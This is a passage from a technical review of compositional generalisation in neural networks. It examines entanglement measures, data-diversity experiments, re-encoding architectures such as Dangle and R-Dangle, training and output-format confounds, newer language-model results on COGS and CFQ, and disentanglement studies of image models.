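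The choice of label matters even more when comparing networks of different sizes. Larger networks generalised better, and their states were more entangled for words and parts of speech but less entangled for bigrams. An experimenter who measured only words would conclude that entanglement helps generalisation.

A correlation over training time or across network sizes could have many common causes, so Conklin also compared ten runs of the medium-sized network that differed only in their random seeds. At the end of training on CFQ, the runs with higher bigram disentanglement generalised better (r = 0.65, p = 0.04), and the result for bigram regularity was similar (r = 0.61, p = 0.06). Differences in training data, architecture or length of training cannot explain these results.

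However, the differences between runs were small. Average accuracy on the held-out questions was 7.6%, and the reported confidence interval implies a standard deviation of about 0.6 percentage points between runs. All ten networks failed on most of the test set, and the measure helped predict which failed slightly less often. With ten runs, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation is wide, from about 0.03 to 0.91. Conklin calculated several measures for three kinds of label and focused on the ones most clearly related to performance, which makes a p-value of 0.04 weaker evidence.

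### Homomorphism error

If representations are compositional, it should be possible to work out the vector for a phrase from the vectors for its parts. An and Du (2026), in *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model*, measure how far a network departs from this. For a modifier such as "twice", they fit an operator g that predicts the vector for a phrase such as "jump twice" from the vector for "jump". The modifier homomorphism error is the average of

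‖ h(jump twice) − g(h(jump)) ‖²

over the phrases with that modifier in the training data, where h is a hidden state at a given layer. A second version, sequence error, predicts the vector for two commands joined by "then" from the vectors for both commands. An and Du fit linear, bilinear and MLP operators and average their errors.

An and Du trained small decoder-only Transformers on artificial commands similar to those in SCAN. In the main experiment, the training commands contained two actions and the held-out commands contained between five and twelve. They inserted up to 15 meaningless tokens, such as "foo" and "bar", at random positions in each training command without changing the correct output. As the number of noise tokens rose from 0 to 15, average accuracy on the held-out commands fell from about 47% to 42%, and modifier error rose from about 0.002 to 0.012. A quadratic or cubic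 curve fitted to the averages for each noise level gave R² = 0.73.

The curve accounts for 73% of the variation in accuracy, but accuracy varies by only about five percentage points. Noise could also be a common cause, making the hidden states more variable and separately making the task harder to learn.

The other experiments give less evidence on whether the measures predict generalisation. Changing the number of layers from one to ten had little effect on accuracy or either error. Networks trained only on commands with a single action had much higher modifier error (0.015–0.018, against 0.005–0.007) and lower accuracy. But they were never trained on two actions joined together, which is enough to explain why they failed on longer commands.

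The way An and Du encode phrases creates a more basic problem. They define the vector for the phrase as the average of the vectors for its parts:

h(jump twice) = ½( h(jump) + h(twice) ).

Both vectors on the right appear to come from the same pass through the network. If the operator receives both, it can predict the phrase perfectly by averaging them, and this would work for any network, even one with random weights. Sequence error has this form, which may be why it stayed almost constant as noise increased, even though the test commands were new precisely because they joined more actions together.

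Modifier error is more informative if the operator receives only h(jump), as in the formula above. The best possible prediction is then half of h(jump) plus half of the expected value of h(twice) given h(jump), and the remaining error is

¼ · average of ‖ h(twice) − E[ h(twice) | h(jump) ] ‖².

This error is a quarter of the variance in the state of "twice" that can't be predicted from the state of "jump". It is relevant to entanglement because it measures how much the representation of "twice" varies with its context, but it doesn't test whether the network builds phrases from their parts. Noise tokens would tend to raise the error because attention can carry them into the state of "twice". The error also depends on scale, so doubling every hidden state would quadruple it. An experimenter could avoid the averaging problem by encoding "jump" and "twice" separately and comparing them with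 the phrase in a full command.

An and Du also penalised modifier error in the training loss. This intervention could in principle provide stronger evidence than the correlation. They compared networks with and without the penalty, using the same noise levels and the same five random seeds. With the penalty, modifier error was lower (p = 1.1 × 10⁻⁴) and held-out accuracy was higher (p = 0.023).

With five seeds, a p-value of 0.023 in a paired test means the average gain was about 1.6 times the standard deviation of the gains. The improvement was fairly consistent across seeds, but the p-value doesn't show how large it was, and An and Du describe it as modest.

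The penalty also has the averaging problem, because its operator receives the vectors for both parts. Once the operator has learned to average them, the penalty is close to zero and hardly constrains the network. Before that, the network can lower the penalty by shrinking its hidden states or making them less variable. Either change might improve accuracy through ordinary regularisation, without making the representations more compositional. Applying the same penalty to unrelated pairs of tokens would be a good control for this.

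### Variety in the training data

Variety in the training data is the most plausible common cause of low entanglement and good generalisation. del Río, Florea and colleagues (2025) varied it directly in *Data Distributional Properties As Inductive Bias for Systematic Generalization*. They gave a Transformer a computer-generated image of three to ten objects and a text description with some attributes hidden, and trained it to fill them in. They kept some combinations of colour and shape out of training. In this experiment, they varied the number of colours from 8 to 216 while keeping the training set at 75,000 images.

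| Colours in training | Shape accuracy, familiar combinations | Shape accuracy, held-out combinations | Colour accuracy, held-out combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 99.6% | 0.6% | 50.5% |
| 27 | 96.9% | 1.5% | 67.5% |
| 64 | 96.9% | 48.5% | 73.0% |
| 125 | 96.1% | 81.8% | 67.0% |
| 216 | 96.3% | 90.0% | 77.9% |

There were three shapes, so guessing would be right about a third of the time. An accuracy of 0.6% suggests that the network inferred shape from colour, which gives the wrong answer for almost every held-out object. With 216 colours, it would have to memorise many more combinations to use the same shortcut.

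More images of the same kind didn't help. With 8 colours, held-out shape accuracy fell from 2.1% to 0.6% as the training set grew from an eighth of the images to all of them. With 216 colours, accuracy reached 81.0% with only a quarter of the images. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* reports a similar pattern. In its basic settings, accuracy dropped by 27–95% on unseen combinations, and extra data didn't solve the problem unless it was also more diverse.

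del Río and colleagues then measured how the representations changed. As the number of colours increased, the DCI scores for disentanglement and completeness rose for the vectors that the network used to predict shape. For the vectors that it used to predict colour, both scores fell, even though held-out colour accuracy improved from 50.5% to 77.9%. So the scores moved in the wrong direction for one of the two factors. This may be partly because DCI looks for factors in single dimensions, and a network probably needs more dimensions to distinguish 216 colours than 8.

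A measure of parallelism did better. To calculate it, subtract the vector for a red cylinder from the vector for a red cube, do the same with a green cylinder and a green cube, and take the cosine similarity of the two differences. Suppose a vector has the form u(shape) + v(colour) + m(shape, colour), as in the earlier decomposition. The first difference is then

u(cube) − u(cylinder) + m(cube, red) − m(cylinder, red).

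The colour term v cancels out. If m is zero, the difference for green objects is the same, and parallelism is 1. Parallelism therefore suits the entanglement explanation better than DCI or the variance ratio does, because harmless additive variation doesn't affect it. Across networks, parallelism correlated at 0.73 with held-out shape accuracy.

But a property of the training data, the normalised mutual information between colour and shape, predicted accuracy about as well. It measures how much an object's colour reveals about its shape, and its correlation with held-out shape accuracy was −0.79. Networks trained on data with lower mutual information also had more parallel representations.

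These results fit two causal accounts. Varied data might make representations more parallel, which then improves generalisation, or it might increase parallelism and improve generalisation separately. On the second account, parallelism should stop predicting accuracy among networks whose training data are equally varied. That would require a correlation of about −0.92 between parallelism and mutual information, assuming that the two published correlations came from the same networks and that mutual information captured everything relevant about the data. Such a correlation is strong but possible. The correlation between additivity and accuracy in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* is similarly ambiguous, because encoders such as CLIP and DINO also differ in their training.

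Mutual information doesn't capture everything relevant to generalisation. del Río and colleagues built datasets with different numbers of colours but similar mutual information, and more colours still led to better generalisation. They also tested whether more colours help because they use up the network's capacity and force it to find a simpler solution. This explanation seems unlikely, because shrinking the network didn't help when there were 8 colours, and when there were 216, doubling the size of its hidden states raised held-out shape accuracy from 90.0% to 93.5%.

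Some changes to the data seem to improve accuracy on one factor by weakening the network's representation of another. With 64 colours in the dataset, limiting each image to three of them raised held-out shape accuracy from 48.5% to 63.3%, but lowered held-out colour accuracy from 73.0% to 58.7%. Randomly shifting the hues in each image raised shape accuracy by a similar amount and lowered colour accuracy by less. A network that becomes better at naming shapes may therefore just represent colour less well, without having learned to represent shape and colour separately.

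Wold, Charpentier and Simon (2025) found similar evidence for text in *Systematic Generalization in Language Models Scales with Information Entropy*. They used SCAN-like commands with two clauses and eight verbs. One verb never appeared in a particular clause during training but always appeared there at test. Wold and colleagues varied the entropy of the verbs in the other clause from 0 bits, when it always contained the same verb, to 3 bits, when all eight were equally common. Accuracy rose with entropy for Transformers, recurrent networks and convolutional networks. Transformers performed about equally well with 3,000 and 6,000 distinct training examples at the same entropy, so the gain didn't come from having more examples.

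The kind of variety mattered too. At 2 bits, Transformers scored close to 100% when all eight verbs appeared, even though one verb filled about 63% of the places, but only about 80% when four verbs appeared equally often.

Wold and colleagues didn't measure representations, but their results suggest that giving r1 several values in the five-symbol training inputs, the control proposed for the toy experiment, might well raise accuracy on r2.

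Wold and colleagues also tested a network whose design makes verbs interchangeable, and it solved the task at every level of entropy, including zero. Varied data are therefore not the only way to get good generalisation on this task.

Comparing random seeds on a fixed dataset would remove data variety as a common cause, but accuracy may vary too little between seeds to test whether entanglement accounts for large failures. With 64 colours, del Río and colleagues report a standard error of 0.6 points over three seeds, which implies that individual runs differed by about one point. Changing the number of colours moved accuracy by 89 points. A better test would keep the data fixed and change the network so that it is less able to mix the factors.

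## Architectures built to disentangle

After their toy experiment, Zheng and Lapata built a model called Dangle (short for "disentangled"), which changes the network but not the training data. An ordinary encoder processes the sentence only once, so the same hidden states have to represent every relation in it. Dangle re-encodes the sentence, together with the output so far, before producing each token. This is meant to let the encoder focus on the words that matter for the next token, much as the marks helped it do in that experiment.

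Dangle and its successors usually handled new combinations better than Transformers of similar size, but it is less clear that they did so by disentangling representations.

### Encoding the sentence at every step

Suppose the input is "A boy ate the cake on the table in a house", and the model has written the formula as far as `table.nmod.`, so that the next token should be "in". Dangle then works as follows:

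1. It joins the sentence, the output so far and a placeholder for the next token into one sequence.
2. A Transformer encoder processes the whole sequence. The hidden states of the words can now depend on the fact that the output has reached `table.nmod.`.
3. An MLP predicts the next token from the placeholder's final hidden state.
4. The model adds this token to the output and returns to step 1.

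This encoder-only version did poorly on translation, so Zheng and Lapata used a second version for that task. Its encoder also processes the sentence and the output so far, but then passes the states of the input words to an ordinary decoder, which predicts the next token.

An ordinary Transformer's running time grows as O(n² + m²) for n input tokens and m output tokens, because attention compares tokens in pairs. Dangle repeats this computation for each output token, so its running time grows as O(m(n² + m²)). For an output formula of 100 tokens, that is roughly 100 times as much computation, ignoring constant factors.

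Zheng and Lapata again appeal to simplicity bias to explain why giving the encoder more information can help disentangle its representations. They argue that if the output so far indicates what comes next, the simplest solution is to use only the relevant words. But the architecture doesn't force the encoder to ignore the other words.

### Results on COGS, CFQ and CoGnition

The COGS results depend on how the network represents word order. Absolute position encodings number the words from the start of the sentence, while relative encodings give the distance between two words. The table shows the percentage of formulas each model got exactly right. Sentences with nested clauses look like "Mary knows that John knows that Emma cooks". T5, like RoBERTa, is pretrained.

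| Model | Nested prepositional phrases | Nested clauses | All new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, absolute positions | 8.9 | 3.4 | 85.5 |
| Dangle, absolute positions | 5.7 | 11.4 | 85.9 |
| Transformer, relative positions | 0.0 | 0.0 | 83.3 |
| Dangle, relative positions | 13.5 | 13.8 | 85.4 |
| T5-base | 18.0 | 12.5 | 85.9 |
| Dangle with RoBERTa | 34.7 | 24.6 | 87.6 |

Dangle raised accuracy on nested prepositional phrases from 0% to 13.5% with relative positions, but lowered it from 8.9% to 5.7% with absolute positions. So re-encoding doesn't reliably help with the type of sentence that motivated it.

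The totals are high because most of the COGS generalisation set is lexical. The set has 21 types of new combination, with 1,000 sentences each. In 18 types, a familiar word appears in a new role, and the other three involve new structures. A model that got every lexical sentence right and every structural one wrong would score 85.7%. With relative positions, the two nesting types contribute about 1.3 points of Dangle's 2.1-point gain, and the rest comes from lexical types. *Compositional Generalization via Structural Identification in a Category-Theoretic Framework* (2026) also separates structural obstacles from lexical ones, on the hypothesis that different COGS types require a learner to treat different things as the same.

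All six models scored 0% on the third structural type. Prepositional phrases modify only objects in training, as in "ate the cake on the table", but modify subjects at test, as in "the cake on the table burned". Zheng and Lapata attribute the failure to the order of terms in the formula. In every training formula, the terms for the verb's agent or theme come before the term for the preposition, but these test formulas require the opposite order. A model could therefore encode "on" well and still fail.

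Dangle benefited much more than the Transformer from deeper training examples. Zheng and Lapata moved the shallower test sentences into the training set to cover nesting up to depth 3, 4 or 5. With relative positions, Dangle's accuracy on prepositional phrases rose from 13.5% to 19.4%, 31.9% and 44.3%, although the remaining test sentences were deeper each time. The Transformer reached only 4.6%. One reason may be that many nouns never occur at depth 2 in the original training set, so a model can learn a false link between nouns and depth. With absolute positions, the difference was much smaller. Dangle scored 13.4% and the Transformer 8.2% with training up to depth 5.

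The largest gain was on CFQ, where a RoBERTa encoder with an ordinary decoder averaged 43.4% over the three test splits and Dangle with RoBERTa averaged 66.1%. A T5 model with 11 billion parameters that wrote its queries in a simplified notation averaged 42.1%, and HPD, a system designed for CFQ, averaged 67.3%.

On CoGnition, Zheng and Lapata measured how often a model mistranslated the new phrase in a sentence. When both models used relative positions, this error rate was 30.5% for the Transformer and 22.8% for Dangle. The share of phrases mistranslated in at least one of five sentence frames was 63.8% for the Transformer and 50.6% for Dangle. One of the phrases was "behind the small doctor on the floor". The training set has many phrases like "behind the small doctor" and "the small doctor on the floor", but very few that combine the two. The Transformer produced translations meaning "the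 small doctor behind the floor" or left out part of the phrase, whereas Dangle translated it correctly in all five frames. This is only one example, but it fits the entanglement explanation well, because the Transformer could handle each relation by itself and confused them only in combination.

### R-Dangle

Re-encoding at every step is impractical for long outputs. The programs a model has to write for SMCalFlow-CS, a dataset of requests about calendars and related tasks, average about 100 tokens and can exceed 400. Zheng and Lapata therefore developed R-Dangle, which re-encodes only at fixed intervals. With an interval of 10, it encodes the input at steps 1, 11, 21 and so on. Between these steps it works like an ordinary Transformer, using the most recent encoding.

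R-Dangle's second change is to the decoder's attention, which gives each input word a key and a value. The keys determine how much weight each word gets, and the values are the information the decoder mixes according to those weights. R-Dangle encodes the values once, from the input alone, and updates only the keys as the output grows.

The reverse arrangement, with fixed keys and updated values, generalised significantly worse. This result is hard to reconcile with the original explanation, in which attention can't help if the encoder's representations are faulty. R-Dangle's values come from an encoder that never processes the output, yet the model generalises better than one that updates both keys and values. The problem may therefore lie more in selecting the right words than in the information stored about them. However, the encoders for keys and values share their top eight layers, so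 training the keys can also change the values.

Zheng and Lapata tested these changes in larger networks with 12 encoder and 12 decoder layers. On CoGnition, the Transformer mistranslated 23.4% of the new phrases, Dangle 19.7% and R-Dangle 16.0%. All three did about equally well on ordinary test sentences, so the gains were specific to new combinations.

They also built ReaCT, a German-to-English translation test made from naturally occurring sentences instead of templates. The training set was IWSLT 2014, and the test sentences came from another corpus, WMT 2014. The selection had three stages:

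1. Remove any sentence with a word that occurs fewer than three times in the training set. This left about 1.3 million sentences.
2. Find the smallest number of word sequences from the training set that can be joined to form each sentence, and divide it by the sentence's length. "But what can we do about this?" needs only two sequences for eight tokens, which gives a low score of 0.25. Keep the 60,000 highest-scoring sentences.
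3. Translate these with ten separately trained Transformers and rank them by how much the models disagree. Discard the top 2,000, which were mostly too noisy to read, and draw 3,000 at random from the next 18,000.

On ReaCT, the Transformer scored 11.4 BLEU, Dangle 11.8 and R-Dangle 12.3. BLEU runs from 0 to 100 and measures overlap with a reference translation, so all three translated badly and the differences were small. The last stage favours sentences that are difficult for Transformers, which could disadvantage the Transformer. But R-Dangle's advantage doesn't seem to depend on that stage. On the full pool of 1.3 million sentences, R-Dangle and the Transformer did about equally well on most sentences, and R-Dangle outperformed the Transformer as the score from the second stage rose.

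Zheng and Lapata added re-encoding to BART, a pretrained sequence-to-sequence model, and tested it on SMCalFlow-CS. They used the version that updates keys and values together, because updating them separately is incompatible with BART. The test requests combine skills from different domains, and training included only a few such examples. Accuracy rose from 32.1% to 36.3% with 8 of these examples, from 47.2% to 50.6% with 16, and from 61.9% to 64.1% with 32. A T5 model with extra synthetic training data reached 51.6%, 61.4% and 70.4% in the same settings. The two methods could be combined, but on this task more varied data helped more than the new architecture.

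With 16 cross-domain examples, a re-encoding interval of 6 gave 50.6% and an interval of 40 gave 50.3%. At an interval of 40, an average program gets only three encodings, so each is used for dozens of predictions. If re-encoding helped by giving each prediction a specialised encoding, most of the gain should have disappeared. On CoGnition, however, longer intervals did hurt. R-Dangle's BLEU fell from 63.4 at an interval of 1 to 62.1 at an interval of 8, compared with 61.9 for the Transformer.

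### Mixing layers instead of re-encoding

Two other models encode the input only once and give later parts of the network direct access to earlier layers. Both designs are based on the belief that the lower layers of a Transformer hold more syntactic information and the upper layers more semantic information, and that the top layer entangles the two.

Lin, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Compose Representations of Different Encoder Layers towards Improving Compositional Generalization*, blame the fact that every decoder layer receives keys and values computed from the same top encoder layer. Their model, CompoSition, gives each decoder layer its own mixtures. The input to the keys of decoder layer l is

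H_key(l) = Σᵢ w_k(l, i) · H(i),

where H(i) is the output of the i-th encoder sublayer and w_k(l, i) is a learned weight. The values have a separate set of weights. All the weights stay fixed after training, so they don't adapt to the sentence or to the output so far.

Zheng and colleagues (a different group from Zheng and Lapata) instead argue that a Transformer's upper layers lose information that lower layers encoded. Each layer adds its input to its output, which should preserve this information, but they consider this shortcut too simple. Their model, LRF, gives each encoder and decoder layer an attention module that can retrieve the outputs of all earlier layers.

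On CoGnition, an ordinary six-layer Transformer mistranslated 28.4% of the new phrases, compared with 20.4% for CompoSition and 20.0% for LRF. CompoSition has almost the same number of parameters as the Transformer, 35 million. LRF has 48 million, but a version with 33 million still mistranslated only 21.1%. On CFQ, CompoSition averaged 59.4% accuracy and LRF 52.4%, compared with 43.4% for the same RoBERTa baseline that Zheng and Lapata used.

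Most of CompoSition's gain seems to come from access to the lower layers. With a single mixture for all decoder layers, the error rate was 22.6%, and separate mixtures lowered it by a further 2.2 points. But access alone isn't enough, since the error rate rose to 37.3% when Zheng and colleagues simply added up the outputs of all earlier layers.

These results are compatible with the entanglement explanation. Attention mixes more context into a word's state at each layer, so lower layers should contain representations that depend less on the rest of the sentence. The results may instead occur because the extra connections make the network easier to train. Both groups found that different layers learned different mixing weights, but this would probably happen in any flexible mixture and doesn't show that the network separates syntax from semantics.

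### Other explanations for the gains

Re-encoding increases the computation per output token and lets the encoder use the output so far. It may also reduce entanglement. Each of these could improve accuracy, and the experiments don't fully separate their effects.

Making the Transformer deeper helps about as much as the first Dangle's re-encoding. On CoGnition, the smaller Transformer has an error rate of 30.5%, compared with 23.4% for the 12-layer Transformer and 22.8% for the first Dangle. Adding re-encoding to the 12-layer model lowered its error rate by 3.7 points, about half the effect it had on the smaller one. R-Dangle's 16.0% is clearly better than the deeper Transformer's result, so capacity doesn't explain all of the improvement. But the models in this comparison had the same number of parameters and used different amounts of computation. A useful control would be a Transformer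 that passes the input through the same layers repeatedly, with no access to the output, until it has used as much computation as R-Dangle.

The CFQ comparison has a different problem. The baseline combines a pretrained RoBERTa encoder with a small, randomly initialised decoder. Dangle has no separate decoder, so RoBERTa's pretrained layers process the output as well. Some of the 22.7-point gain could come from this difference, especially since Zheng and Lapata found on COGS that a pretrained decoder was critical for good performance.

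CompoSition avoids both difficulties because it encodes the input only once and keeps the randomly initialised decoder. It still gained 16.0 points on CFQ, about 70% of Dangle's gain. On CoGnition, it lowered the error rate by 8.0 points, slightly more than the first Dangle did. Large gains are therefore possible without target context or repeated encoding. This makes better representations a more plausible common cause of the gains, although CompoSition's are not necessarily less entangled.

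The direct evidence for disentangling is Dangle's lower variance ratio, which may partly reflect its higher accuracy. R-Dangle's intervals allow a better test of the claim, because they change how often the model re-encodes without changing the number of parameters. If entanglement is the mechanism, a measure such as parallelism should improve as the interval gets shorter, and networks with the same parallelism should generalise about equally well whatever their interval. Zheng and Lapata report accuracy at several intervals, but not entanglement.

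Consistency regularisation targets entanglement more directly, by training a network to represent a word similarly in different sentences. In the comparison by Lin and colleagues, a Transformer trained this way had an error rate of 20.2% on CoGnition with only 25 million parameters, and a RoBERTa version averaged 62.1% accuracy on CFQ. Both results are about as good as those of the new architectures. However, the method also trains the network to make consistent predictions, which may explain part of the gain.

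### Training settings

Some of the failures that these architectures were meant to fix had simpler causes. In *The Devil is in the Detail*, Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) re-examined the Transformer with which Kim and Linzen had scored 35% on new combinations in COGS. Kim and Linzen had used early stopping, ending training when performance on a validation set stopped improving. That set contained only ordinary sentences, nearly all of which any reasonable model soon gets right, so training ended while generalisation was still improving. Disabling early stopping in the original code raised accuracy to 65%.

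The original result was also unstable. Changing the random seed from 1 to 2 reduced accuracy to 2.5%. Csordás and colleagues then changed the learning rate, the scale of the word and position vectors and one other setting, and reached about 81% with little variation between seeds. In one comparison that varied only the scale, accuracy was 62% without scaling and 80% with the best scheme, while both versions scored 100% on ordinary sentences.

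This undermines the original COGS scores as evidence for entanglement, but it weakens the case for Dangle less. Zheng and Lapata chose the settings for both models using a small sample of the new combinations, and their baseline scored over 83%. The tuned Transformer's 81% is also below the 85.7% that a model could reach without any structural generalisation, so better training may have fixed mainly the lexical failures.

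Two of the other results from Csordás and colleagues suggest the same limit:

- On CFQ, their best models averaged 20% over the three splits, compared with 19% for the original baseline. Their changes hardly helped where the test questions combined rules in the most unfamiliar ways.
- On SCAN commands with longer outputs than in training, relative positions raised accuracy from 0% to 20% when training stopped at 22 actions. Training had omitted some combinations entirely, and these made up 80% of the test set. When training went up to 26 actions, one model with relative positions reached 100%.

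Relative positions seem to have solved the problem of length but mostly not that of new combinations. Dangle's largest gains on COGS also came with relative positions, so it would be useful to test whether those gains came from new combinations of relations or just from longer sentences.

Ontañón, Ainslie and colleagues (2021), in *Making Transformers Solve Compositional Tasks*, varied a wider range of design choices. The type of position encoding, the type of decoder, the sharing of weights between layers and the form of the target output all had a large effect on generalisation. None of these changes was intended to reduce entanglement, but they may still have altered it, since different choices could lead to different internal representations. The results therefore don't strictly contradict the entanglement explanation.

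### Output format

The form of the target output matters especially for COGS. According to *A Survey on Compositional Learning of AI Models* (2024), Ontañón and colleagues got the best COGS result at the time by turning the task into sequence tagging, in which the network labels the input words instead of writing a formula token by token. On CFQ, a simpler intermediate notation also improved accuracy considerably. In both cases, someone had to design a format for the specific task. These results suggest that some networks represent the input well enough but fail to write the answer in the required form.

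*ReCOGS* supports this. It rewrote the COGS formulas in equivalent forms and removed demands unrelated to meaning, after which even baseline models began to succeed on generalisation types that had looked impossible. The revised benchmark remained very challenging, so the format explains only part of the difficulty.

Scoring adds to the problem. *A Theorem-Proving-Based Evaluation of Neural Semantic Parsing* (2025) points out that exact match, the usual measure for COGS, treats "p and q" as different from "q and p". Exact match also counts a formula as wrong if only its variable names differ.

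This could affect the 0% on subject modifiers. The correct formula for "The cake on the table burned" contains

`cake.nmod.on(x1, x4) AND burn.theme(x5, x1)`.

A model that has learned to write the verb's terms first might produce the target's two terms in the opposite order. Exact match would mark this output wrong even though its meaning is the same. Rescoring the existing outputs without regard to order would show how many failures are due to order alone. If most are, the 0% score is weak evidence of how networks represent the preposition.

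Nested phrases cause a related difficulty. Twelve nested phrases of three words each push the position numbers in the formula to about 40, probably beyond any number in the training set. A network might represent all twelve relations correctly but still fail to write `x37`. This may be why T5 and even Dangle with RoBERTa got most of the deeply nested sentences wrong.

### Equivalent combinations and coverage

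Format and training settings can make networks look worse at systematic generalisation than they are. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, describe how benchmarks can also make them look better. Their tasks apply a sequence of simple functions to a string. For example, "filter" keeps only the vowels, and "mode" returns the most frequent letter. Applied to "banana", these two functions give "a" in either order, so a network trained on one order can get the other right without having learned to combine the functions. Pruthi and colleagues call this composition equivalence.

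The experiments tested small Transformers, trained to give the final output directly, on new sequences of functions. When the functions were random one-to-one substitutions of letters, different sequences almost never had the same effect, and accuracy on new sequences was 0%, even with only two functions. Adding a function that leaves the string unchanged created many equivalent sequences, and accuracy became nearly perfect. With more varied functions, accuracy rose from close to 0% to roughly 80% as the share of test sequences with an equivalent in training increased from none to all.

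Pruthi and colleagues found something similar in a larger pretrained model, Llama3-8B, which they fine-tuned to predict the output of programs from LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark. Accuracy rose substantially on test functions that had other implementations in the fine-tuning set, but only slightly on those that did not. This held even after they replaced the function names with random strings.

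Composition equivalence probably explains little of Dangle's success. A COGS sentence with an extra nested phrase has a different meaning from every training sentence, so the model can't reuse a complete answer. Composition equivalence is a more serious problem for tests on programs or mathematical functions, where different combinations often produce the same result.

The same study identifies a second factor, module coverage, that fits COGS better. Coverage is how closely the positions and neighbours of each function in training match those at test. Accuracy fell steadily as the two diverged, even in models trained to write out the intermediate steps, which otherwise generalised nearly perfectly to new sequences of the same length. In the COGS training data, the term for a preposition never comes before the terms for the verb, and many nouns never occur in deeply nested phrases. These gaps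 in coverage could cause failures with or without entanglement, though entanglement may also determine how much a given gap lowers a network's accuracy. Dangle and the Transformer had the same gaps in every comparison, so coverage alone can't explain why one did better. Pruthi and colleagues also studied only sequences of functions, so whether their results extend to the tree-like structure of sentences is still unknown.

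### Scores of newer models

The results for Dangle and its successors come from small networks trained between 2021 and 2023. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (Fu and Liu, 2026) reports newer scores for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, pretrained language models with about 8 and 7 billion parameters. Fu and Liu fine-tuned each model on the correct outputs, then trained it further with reinforcement learning, which rewards complete answers instead of individual tokens. The table lists their CFQ results beside the earlier ones.

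| Model | Mean CFQ accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer trained from scratch, tuned settings | 20% | Csordás and colleagues |
| RoBERTa with an ordinary decoder | 43.4% | Zheng and Lapata |
| LRF with RoBERTa | 52.4% | Zheng and colleagues |
| CompoSition with RoBERTa | 59.4% | Lin and colleagues |
| Dangle with RoBERTa | 66.1% | Zheng and Lapata |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 78.7% | Fu and Liu |
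| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | 81.1% | Fu and Liu |
| Llama-3.1-8B, with reinforcement learning | 83.9% | Fu and Liu |

Ordinary fine-tuning of a newer language model therefore beats every architecture designed to disentangle. This result is compatible with the entanglement explanation, because larger pretrained models may have less entangled representations. They may also have learned similar queries during pretraining, which would make the test combinations less new to them than to the earlier networks.

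On COGS, the fine-tuned models scored 81.1% and 82.1%, and reinforcement learning raised the scores to at most 83.9%. These scores are no higher than those of Zheng and Lapata's small Transformer, but the test sets may differ, because Fu and Liu list 3,000 test sentences and the full generalisation set has 21,000. They give no separate scores for structural types, so it is unclear whether newer models handle deep nesting any better. Both models did badly on SCAN commands with long outputs, where no version scored above 24%.

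Pretraining seems to matter a great deal, because small Transformers trained only on COGS still generalise poorly. *Poly-attention* (2026) compares ordinary attention with tree-attention, which can relate more than two tokens at once. Both models got about 97.5% of ordinary test sentences exactly right. On new combinations, tree-attention reached about 40% in only four of ten runs, and ordinary attention did worse on average.

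None of these studies tested the strongest current models, which are far more capable than Llama-3.1-8B, so the scores are best read as a lower bound on what language models can now do.

Fu and Liu also found evidence that some of the remaining errors arise when the model chooses between candidate answers. On the third CFQ split, Llama's first answer was right 77.9% of the time after fine-tuning and 83.4% after reinforcement learning. When each model gave ten answers, at least one was right for 83.3% and 83.6% of questions respectively. The fine-tuned model could already produce nearly all the correct answers that reinforcement learning seemed to add, but it often ranked a more familiar pattern higher. For these questions, it had kept enough information about the new combination to answer correctly.

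## Tests that start from separate factors

Dangle and its successors rely on training to separate the factors, so they may fail only because training didn't separate them well enough. Experiments with artificial images can rule this out, because the experimenter knows the factors behind every image and can give a network a separate code for each. Several groups have done this or something close to it, and their networks still failed on many new combinations. Disentangled representations at one stage of a network are therefore not enough for systematic generalisation. Whether this counts against the entanglement explanation depends on how later layers process those representations.

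### Image models with held-out combinations

Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, trained variational autoencoders on two sets of artificial images and tested how well they reconstructed combinations missing from training. Each dSprites image has one flat shape, which varies in form, size, angle, and horizontal and vertical position. The 3D Shapes images show an object in a room and vary in six factors, including the colours of the floor, the wall and the object. The researchers held out images in three ways:

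- Recombination-to-element leaves out one combination of all the factors. For dSprites, they divided the range of each factor into three, which gives 243 combinations, and removed one of them (small ellipses at certain angles in one corner).
- Recombination-to-range leaves out every image that combines certain values of some factors. In one version, training had no squares on the right-hand side, although it had squares on the left and other shapes on the right. This removes about a sixth of the images.
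- Extrapolation leaves out some values entirely, such as every position on the right. It isn't a test of systematic generalisation, because the parts themselves are new.

The networks reconstructed the single missing combination but failed in the other two conditions, however disentangled their codes were. Montero and colleagues also removed the encoder and gave a decoder the true value of every factor. This decoder had lower reconstruction error than the full autoencoders but still couldn't draw squares on the right. When reconstruction failed, entangled networks tended to put a blob in the correct place, while more disentangled ones drew the most similar shape they had seen there in training.

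Simple reconstruction might not be enough to make a network learn how factors combine, so the researchers also tried a composition task. The network received two images and an instruction such as "shape", and had to redraw the first image with the shape from the second. When one combination was missing from training, the error (a negative log-likelihood, where lower is better) was 37 on training images and 14 on test images. When a whole range of combinations was missing, the error was 50 on training images and 346 on test images. The comparison is imperfect because the disentanglement scores also differed: 0.96 in the condition where the network succeeded and 0.71 in the one where it failed.

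These failures could come from an encoder that gives a new combination the wrong code, or from a decoder that draws the wrong image from the right code. Montero, Bowers and colleagues, in *Lost in Latent Space* (2022), found that the encoder caused failures too. They used the composition task again, but made the network build each coordinate of the new code from the same coordinate of the two old ones. According to the paper's appendix, more flexible ways of combining the codes led to poor disentanglement.

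The resulting codes were highly disentangled on training images, but the codes for held-out images shifted towards those for familiar images and often overlapped with them. The same happened when the researchers trained encoders to output the true factor values directly. It also happened when they trained a full network on all the images, froze its decoder and retrained only the encoder without the held-out combinations.

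These encoders are entangled in the sense relevant to the table and house example. If the code for "square" changes when the square moves to the right, the representation of shape depends on position. The networks looked disentangled because the disentanglement score covered only familiar combinations of factors. The encoder results therefore fit the entanglement explanation quite well, but the results from the decoder that received the true factor values are harder to reconcile with it.

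Montero and colleagues also found conditions in which the networks succeeded. Networks trained without certain pairings of warm floor colours and cold wall colours reconstructed the missing pairings and gave them roughly the right codes. The floor and the wall occupy different pixels, so a network can learn each colour separately. Montero and colleagues call such factors non-interactive. Shape and position are interactive, because together they determine the same pixels.

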